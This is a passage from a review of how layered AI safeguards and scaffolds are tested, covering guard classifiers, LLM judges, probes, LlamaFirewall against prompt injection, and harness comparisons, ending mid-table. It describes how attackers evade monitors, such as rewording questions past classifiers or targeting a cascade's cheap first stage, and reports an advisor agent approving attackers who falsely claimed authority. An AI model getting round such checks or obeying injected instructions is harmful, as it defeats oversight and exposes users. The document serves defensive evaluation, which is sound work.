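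*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) also reports a gain from stacking guards, in an agent that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to plan a search, gather sources and write a report. The agent handled 32.4% of harmful cases successfully without guards, 45.1% with a guard on the user's request, 48.4% with another on the plan, and 53.7% with guards at every stage. The full set beat the request guard alone by nearly 9 points. False refusals fell from 13.7% to 6.4% when the first guard was added and barely changed after that. But the guards were added cumulatively, and this kind of test tends to favour the one added first.

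### Two judges or a judge and a rule

The best evidence on which layers to combine comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of five safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before software carries them out. Four are language models that judge each action, and the fifth is a set of 174 text-matching rules. Yang ran all five on the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

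Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses had been independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%. Both pairs missed fewer dangerous actions than either member alone, and adding the rules to a judge helped far more than adding the second judge, even though the rules were weaker on their own.

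Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Two layers with independent misses would score 2, and two equally good layers that missed exactly the same actions would score 1. When Yang counted actions that a layer sent for human review as misses, pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and pairs of a judge and the rules scored between 1.9 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

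A layer's own score can be misleading. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the share of dangerous actions that the rule layer missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, a 20% reduction. But the new rules caught none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges, so they didn't improve the stack.

These results come from actions that nobody adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them. All three collections of actions came from the project that built the rules, and its developers had used some of the same cases to find gaps and add rules. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection they did not target. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of a judge and the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. These miss rates also don't count the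 harmless actions that each combination would block.

When a stack can escalate actions to a person, its measured accuracy can depend on how those escalations are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those referrals count as catches, which would make it the most accurate judge, and 9.8% if they don't. Yang found that this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether someone will review the referred actions and stop the dangerous ones.

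### The same guardrails around different models

A layer that helps one model may do nothing for another, just as the voting defence did nothing for Llama-2. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models in a simulated nuclear control room. Five AI agents run the plant, and an attacker sends them messages over up to ten turns, with limited feedback after each one. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as the ability to remove heat from the core. The simulator determines whether a function has been lost, which avoids the grading errors that affect tests of harmful text.

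Lee and colleagues tested every combination of three factors: whether the plant was running normally or leaking coolant, whether ten guardrails were all on or all off, and whether a safety advisor was present or absent. They ran 72 sessions per model in each of the eight conditions, apart from a few that crashed. The percentages are the share of sessions in which the attack succeeded.

| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails off | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails on |
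|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, no advisor | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Normal running, advisor | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak, no advisor | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Coolant leak, advisor | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All conditions | 27.1% | 20.2% | 36.4% | 38.5% |

Overall, the guardrails reduced attack success by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails depend on agents producing recognisable structures, such as formal action requests, and that Haiku's harmful turns were more often ordinary prose. If so, the same guardrails protect a model less when its output contains fewer of these structures.

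The averages are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the sessions were independent, the reduction for GPT-5.4-mini would be borderline statistically significant, while the increase for Haiku and the difference between the two effects (*p* is about 0.09) could easily be due to chance. The difference between two individual conditions with success rates near a third has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The contrast is clearest in normal running with the advisor, where the guardrails nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini but not on Haiku. Lee and colleagues caution that this result needs repeating because it comes from one condition and a single random seed.

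The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, so the two models didn't face identical attacks. All ten guardrails were switched on or off together, so the results don't show which of them helped. Even with all ten off, a rule-based action classifier and a simulated approval step remained, so the baseline team still had some protection.

The advisor is another AI agent that reviews the team's decisions, and it ran on the same model as the rest of the team. In normal operation with the guardrails on, adding the advisor cut attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Haiku. A possible explanation, based on the logs, is that the Haiku advisor approved many requests from attackers who falsely claimed authority, while the GPT-5.4-mini advisor rejected the same requests.

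That condition exaggerates the difference, however. Averaged over all four combinations of scenario and guardrails, the advisor lowered attack success for both models, from 25% to 22% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 39% to 36% for Haiku. During the coolant leak with the guardrails off, it was GPT-5.4-mini that did worse with an advisor, with attacks succeeding 40.3% of the time instead of 23.6%. Changing the team's model also changed the advisor's, so the experiment can't separate the quality of the advice from the team's response to it. Pairing a GPT-5.4-mini advisor with a Haiku team would help separate the two.

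Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models. Fifty attacks succeeded against at least one model and none against all four, which they present as a case for requiring several different models to approve each action. But each model failed in only 9% to 12% of the sessions. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about 55 attacks to beat at least one model and almost certainly none to beat all four. The failures are therefore close to independent, which is encouraging compared with Yang's judges. The result would be more convincing with the control that Alotaibi and Ahmed used, because two runs of the same model might also fail on different attacks.

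## How have developers tested the layers they deploy?

In January 2025, Anthropic described two classifiers meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

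Their main test, which produced the fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% mentioned earlier, used a null baseline of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safety training but no classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 real conversations, so the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

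Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing the trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions to do the same job. All three versions of this substitute did worse on attack success, refusals and cost, so training the classifiers was worthwhile.

In a smaller test, Sharma and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using a sample of prompts that paid testers had written to attack an earlier prototype. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and safety training reduced this to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers that got past the other parts. But the researchers report no result for the output classifier without the input classifier, so we don't know whether it could have achieved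 most of the reduction alone.

The starting rate was probably low because the testers had attacked the full prototype. Many had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so even an unprotected model often gave harmless answers. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have released it in that form.

The average conversation behind the 23.7% figure had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Both classifiers came from the same model, so by a rough estimate the output classifier, which processed only 3% of the text, accounted for less than one percentage point of the extra compute. If it also stops three-quarters of the remaining attacks, it adds a lot of protection for little compute, although the two figures come from different versions of the system.

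A software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Because of this error, one of the testers' reports seemed at first to show that the whole prototype had been defeated. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed the error.

### One classifier in place of two

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs of the system. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

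| System | Model it protected | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Relative computation | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

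The exchange classifier, which checks the question and answer together, had less than half the vulnerability rate of the separate classifiers, but this could easily be chance. It received 24.5% of all queries, so if the two systems were equally secure, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of falling among its queries. The probability that two or fewer would do so is about 0.25, and even that assumes the vulnerabilities are independent.

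The two systems in the comparison also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unimportant because the classifiers provide most of the protection. They are probably right about the large gap between having classifiers and not having them, but a difference between models could still explain part of a twofold gap. The new system also used a larger classifier to check answers, so the improvement may come partly from the classifier's size and not from checking both sides of the conversation. However, the researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the new system didn't gain its advantage by being stricter on those conversations.

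The time testers needed is weak evidence in the same direction. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail. These attacks took an average of 27 hours, by the testers' estimates. Only one attack did as well against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could keep an output classifier alongside the exchange classifier as an extra layer, but they used the simpler design, so their results can't show whether the old output classifier would still have added anything.

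### A first stage that saves money

The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so the next version was a cascade of two classifiers. The first checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the second. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. The cascade should therefore use about 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43, times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything.

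The first classifier is there for the saving, not to catch more attacks, just as pyridoxine contributes to a tuberculosis treatment by reducing toxicity. The second classifier never receives an attack that the first lets through, so on a fixed list of attacks the cascade can't catch more than the second would alone at the same threshold. A tester who removed the first classifier and measured only attack success would conclude that it was useless or slightly harmful.

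The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Switching to the newer second classifier alone would have cut computation threefold, so adding the cascade roughly halved the remaining computation.

This is a good reason to use a cascade if it is about as safe as the system it replaces. The measured vulnerability rates were almost identical, at 0.00878 and 0.00885 per thousand queries, but they are based on five and two vulnerabilities respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between them runs from about one-sixth to ten, so the cascade could be much safer or much less safe. Cunningham and colleagues had also changed the test conditions, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the maximum reward and giving testers sample questions to practise on. No one in the paid programme found an attack that made the system answer every question in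 as much detail as an unprotected model, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A first stage can also prevent false refusals. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that a two-stage system was often slightly more accurate than its strongest classifier alone. They think this is because the two classifiers make different mistakes. With a low enough threshold, the first stage clears many harmless prompts that the second would have blocked, and lets through few of the attacks the second would have caught. The developer can then make the second stage stricter without increasing the total number of false refusals.

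These tests used fixed prompts about biological weapons, including some that people had written to attack other classifiers. An attacker who knows about the cascade only needs to write a prompt that gets labeled harmless by the classifier that uses less compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test adaptive attacks, so the small gain in accuracy may not last once attackers adapt.

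They also compared several monitors that need little computation, each on its own. A linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model, while adding almost none itself. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much. With either method as the first stage, the system used less than a tenth as much computation as the strongest classifier alone and was not significantly less accurate.

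### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

Before building their final system around a probe, Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe and two external classifiers, separately and in pairs, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by paid testers. They set each configuration to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, lower than the smaller external classifier's and almost as low as the larger one's. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave a much lower rate than either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers' scores gave only a modest improvement, even though that pair took more compute to run.

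A system that averages scores works differently from one that blocks whenever either layer objects. Two moderately high scores can add up to a refusal even if neither would be enough alone, and a low score from one detector can cancel a false alarm from the other. If the detectors usually make the same mistakes, however, averaging changes very little. For two equally good detectors whose errors have correlation *r*, averaging reduces the spread of the errors to

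√((1 + *r*) / 2)

of its original size. When *r* is 1, the spread doesn't change.

In an invented example where scores follow bell curves, two detectors each miss 1.4% of attacks when they refuse 0.1% of harmless exchanges. At the same refusal rate, the average of their scores misses about 1.0% of attacks if the correlation between them, *r*, is 0.9, and about 0.24% if *r* is 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern. Their probe and larger external classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than their two external classifiers did, even though the team trained all three detectors on similar examples. The external classifiers are separate language models that process the text directly, while the probe uses the protected model's activations. Layers trained on similar data can therefore still complement each other if they work in different ways.

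Cunningham and colleagues chose how much weight to give each score using the same attacks on which they measured success, which makes the pairs look better than they are. For the probe and the larger classifier, equal weights worked nearly as well, so the effect is probably small. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did, so it would be stricter with a chemistry student even though the 0.1% setting made the detectors equally strict on WildChat.

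Developers tested two parts of the probe's design, separately and together. One averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd word doesn't cause a refusal. The other concentrates training on the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. Each reduced attack success on its own, and using both reduced it most.

The final system, in which the probe decides which exchanges go to the larger classifier, uses about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier and an eighth of that of the earlier cascade. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

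In about 1,700 hours of attacks, paid testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. This rate isn't clearly better than the original 13 in 695,000, since the same calculation as before gives a probability of about 0.15. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than that for better security. The testers attacked only the complete system, so the separate results for the probe and the classifier come from the fixed set of earlier attacks, with a different Claude model.

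### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced a similar choice when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares the probes with Gemini models that classify the same requests according to written instructions. Here are results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the probe that the researchers selected for further tests:

| Type of request | Flash's error rate | Probe's error rate |
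|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain requests for attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long inputs | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attack requests over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks | 20.7% | 42.5% |

An error is a false alarm for the first two types and a miss for the others. The probe is better against known jailbreaks and in long inputs, while Flash is better against new jailbreaks and attacks that develop over several messages, so combining them is promising. If a system blocked every request that either one flagged, it would miss at most 9.6% of attacks, averaged over the five types, compared with 11.5% for Flash alone and 16.5% for the probe alone. But for each type of harmless request, it would also have at least as many false alarms as the worse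 of the two.

The researchers built a cascade instead. If the probe's score is very low, the request goes through, and if the score is very high, the system treats the request as an attack. Only requests in between go to Flash. In Anthropic's final system, by contrast, a high probe score always triggers the second classifier, which can lower the combined score and prevent a refusal.

They judged each system by a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, and the researchers report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The error rose again when too many requests went to Flash, so Flash helped mainly where the probe was unsure.

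The saving is convincing, but the gain in accuracy is less so because most of the systems' confidence intervals overlap. The ranking also depends on the weights, so a developer who cared more about missed attacks might prefer a probe that flagged more requests. The researchers also say that their methods, including the cascade, don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### Meta's test of two layers and their combination

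Meta uses LlamaFirewall, its set of safeguards for AI agents, in its own products. Two of its layers are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will process, such as a web page or an email. PromptGuard is a small classifier that checks incoming text for signs of an attack. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to check whether the agent's reasoning and actions still match what the user asked for.

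Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, tested all four combinations of these two layers.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both layers | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck is the strongest single component. Adding PromptGuard to it stops about 40% of the remaining attacks and reduces completed tasks by only 0.4 percentage points, so PromptGuard seems well worth including. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard stops more attacks, but it reduces completed tasks by 4.3 points and causes a much longer delay. Someone whose agent can't do much damage might reasonably use PromptGuard alone.

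The two layers tend somewhat to miss the same attacks. The measured success rate against the pair was 1.75%, compared with the roughly 1.2% expected if their misses were unrelated. The overlap ratio introduced earlier is about 1.4, where 1 means the misses are unrelated.

This full factorial test is useful, but it was easy for layered defences. Chennabasappa and colleagues applied the safeguards to recordings of ten models instead of running the agents again. They counted an attack as stopped if either layer flagged it at any point, so adding a layer could never increase attack success. The recordings contained only one kind of prompt injection, and nobody had adapted it to PromptGuard or AlignmentCheck. The comparison left out a third layer, CodeShield, which looks for insecure code and found 79% of the insecure examples in a separate test.

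### Prompt injection with and without safeguards

Developers also report prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. These results usually show how much the safeguards help as a group. A chart from Anthropic is more informative because it shows attack success rates for the company's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, with no added safeguards, with the old ones and with an improved set. The attacker is automated and tries many known techniques.

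| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards clearly helped every model. The old safeguards cut attack success by about 3 percentage points for the two Sonnet models, but their effect on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 was small enough to be due to chance. Each configuration had roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If Anthropic had compared only the improved product with the bare model, the chart would not have shown that the old safeguards did so little for Opus 4.5.

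The measured effect of safeguards depends on the test. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attacks on an agent that used a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards helped, but few people would call the protected agent safe against a persistent attacker. In a restricted coding environment, no attacks succeeded even without safeguards, so an extra layer could not have shown a benefit.

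The safeguards did far better in the browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic published in May. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of individual attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Without safeguards, the rate was 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the same safeguards could lower Mythos Preview's rate by at most 5.9 percentage points.

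By July, Claude Opus 5's browser agent had an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Once a system scores zero on a test, developers need harder attacks to find out whether another safeguard would help.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also compares the model with and without one layer, the system prompt. The model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it receives on claude.ai than through the programming interface without a system prompt. This is encouraging, since the refusal prompt that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did nothing against their longer search. But the result is not evidence that Anthropic's prompt would stop a determined attacker.

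OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covers less. VentureBeat describes a single section on prompt injection, which reports tests of known attacks against connectors, the links between the model and outside services.

### Layers without a test of their own

Many deployed layers still have no published test that isolates their effect. In its browser tests, Anthropic switched the safeguards on and off as a group, so the results can't show whether one of them provides nearly all the protection, as the guard classifier did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. A leave-one-out test of the improved set would be an obvious next step, because Anthropic already has an automated attacker and can run thousands of attempts per configuration.

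Layers that act after a conversation are harder to test. OpenAI lists offline abuse detection among the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, but none of the experiments described here measures what such a layer adds. Testers can't measure it by running a list of prompts, because its benefit depends on how quickly the developer finds and stops people who misuse the model. A useful test would have to follow simulated attackers over days or weeks, with and without the detection system, and record how much harmful help they got before losing access.

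## Do tools, scaffolds and extra agents improve on the model alone?

Developers also add components to make a model more capable. Most of these belong to the code that manages the model's prompts, memory and tools, called a scaffold or harness. A coding scaffold, for example, sends the model a bug report, then runs the commands the model writes and returns the output until the model submits a fix or runs out of budget. Once the record of earlier steps gets long, the scaffold also determines which parts the model can still read.

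A model with no scaffold can't run a command, so on many tasks the null baseline has to be the simplest loop that lets the model act. Testers also have to account for how much computation each scaffold uses, because elaborate scaffolds often call the model many times, and that can raise its score even if the rest of the design is useless.

### Simple baselines at the same cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed how easily researchers can credit an agent's design for gains that come from extra computation. They re-tested three published agents, LATS, LDB and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents run the model's code on example tests and, if it fails, debug it, reflect on the error or search for another solution.

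The researchers compared the agents with simple strategies. "Retry" asks the same model again whenever its code fails the example tests, for up to five attempts in total. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

| System | Problems solved | Cost of one run |
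|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LATS cost about 70 times as much as GPT-4 alone and solved slightly fewer problems. LDB beat GPT-4 alone, but warming, which asks GPT-4 again when an attempt fails, did just as well as LDB for well under half the cost. Someone who compared LDB only with GPT-4 alone would have credited its debugging method with a gain that asking again can produce.

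Retrying has limits too. If each attempt had an independent 89.6% chance of success and the example tests caught every mistake, two attempts would solve 98.9% of the problems. In practice, up to five attempts solved only 92% to 93%. Some wrong programs pass the example tests, and some problems are hard for the model every time, just as some attacks are hard for every detector.

These models are old and the problems are easy. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks. Retrying also requires a way to recognise wrong answers, which many tasks lack.

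In a second experiment, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, some additions did help. Llama-3-70B found all the necessary articles for 44.8% of questions with a plain prompt, 52.7% with instructions on how to format its searches, and 62.2% with both the instructions and worked examples. But the instructions alone lowered GPT-3.5's score from 43.6% to 37.7%. The researchers also cut Llama's running cost by about 40% by choosing the examples for cost as well as accuracy, and its score fell by only a point or two.

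### How much of the score is due to the scaffold?

The same model's score can vary widely between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

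Other comparisons found very little difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran three models with three scaffolds each on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. For two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the only significant difference between scaffolds was 1.7 points. The third, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one scaffold than with the other two. Token use also varied, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

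*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, also finds that the choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold. The best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the 0.087 difference between the best and worst scaffolds.

These results are compatible, because each depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. A model may score about the same with three competent coding scaffolds, while a scaffold that doesn't suit the task can halve its score. Including a very weak model in the comparison makes the choice of model look more important.

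Averages can also hide interactions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a way to separate them, by splitting each score into

overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

Suppose model X scores 60% with scaffold 1 and 40% with scaffold 2, while model Y scores 40% and 60%. Both scaffolds average 50%, so the harness effect is zero, yet choosing the right scaffold raises either model's score by 20 points. *MedicalHarness* therefore counts the interaction between model and harness as part of the harness's share of the variation. The regression behind the Harbor figures estimates a single effect for each scaffold across all models, so it could miss this pattern.

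*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain. Someone comparing models should therefore test each with several scaffolds, while someone choosing a product can test the model with the scaffold they will use.

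Small tests can exaggerate the effects of tools, scaffolds and extra agents. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Chance variation between single trials was about two tasks.

### One agent or several?

A multi-agent system divides work among several copies of a model or several different models. The natural comparison is with one agent that has the same tools and total budget.

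Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software joins their answers together. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns tasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team the agents debate until they agree, and a hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others exchange messages. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. (One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.)

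Here are the average success rates for the single agent and the centralised team:

| Type of task | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Decentralised teams scored somewhat higher than a single agent at web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Every kind of team did much better at financial analysis and much worse at planning. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was a relative loss of 0.3%, but results varied too much between tasks for this average to be a good guide to any particular one.

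Logs of the agents' actions help explain the two extremes. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, though only the third was necessary. Financial questions were easier to divide. One agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings.

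The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for a single agent and 21.5 for a centralised team. Since the two had nearly the same average success rate, this implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the planning result is even more convincing, because the teams lost despite extra computation. The gain in financial analysis is less certain, because some of it may have come from that computation.

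The researchers also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but its statistical support is weaker than that suggests. It depends on an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which the researchers downgraded to a "directional" pattern after accounting for having only six benchmarks. Teams also helped little with command-line tasks, even though a single agent solved only 34.4% of them, which is below the threshold.

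In the study, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that errors cause while the agents are running, not how often teams fail. A team's failure rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both kinds of system the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent did as well as the teams or better. They explain this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything the first agent has read, and *M* is the message it writes from *C* for the next agent, then

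*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Passing on a message can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Real models can overlook things in a long, cluttered context, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this happens or when the teams get more computation. They also found that the settings meant to limit a model's thinking don't always work properly, particularly for Gemini 2.5, which can make teams look better than they are.

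### Mixing models or sampling the best one

Combining models seems like a good way to use their different strengths. In a mixture of agents, several models answer the same question, and another model, the aggregator, uses their answers to write a final one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. The score is the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

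Mixture-of-Agents could have beaten GPT-4 Omni even if the variety of models didn't help. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore compared combining answers from six different models with combining six answers from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, which they call Self-MoA. They used the same aggregator for both.

| System | Score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
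| Best model, one answer | 53.1% |
| Six different models, combined | 59.1% |
| Best model, six answers combined | 65.7% |

The mixture scored 6 points higher than its strongest member, so it would pass a test against the strongest single component. But Self-MoA, which sampled that member six times, gained more than twice as much with the same number of model calls. This doesn't show that a single model is enough, because Self-MoA used a different model to combine the answers. Wang and colleagues got a different result from a similar comparison, and Li and colleagues suspect that Wang's group sampled a weaker model.

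Li and colleagues also tried three small models, one specialising in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. On each subject, six answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures, but choosing that specialist requires the developer to know which subject a question belongs to. When they combined the three subjects and sampled only the best all-round model, two of the 13 mixtures beat it, by 0.35 and 0.17 points. These small gains are doubtful because the two mixtures were picked as the best of 13 after the results were known.

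Variety helped when quality was equal. Across more than 70 mixtures, both quality and variety were associated with better results, but quality had the larger effect on all three subjects. Different weaknesses are more useful in a safeguard that blocks whenever any detector flags a problem, because one good detector is enough to stop an attack, whereas an aggregator has to identify the right answer, and every weak model adds wrong answers for it to reject.

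### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and is scored on how many actions this takes compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

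ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own memory features. For Astra, these features carry the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replace long conversations with summaries, which is called compaction.

OpenAI had already tried this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

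The two headline scores for Astra come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. The fair comparison is along each row:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
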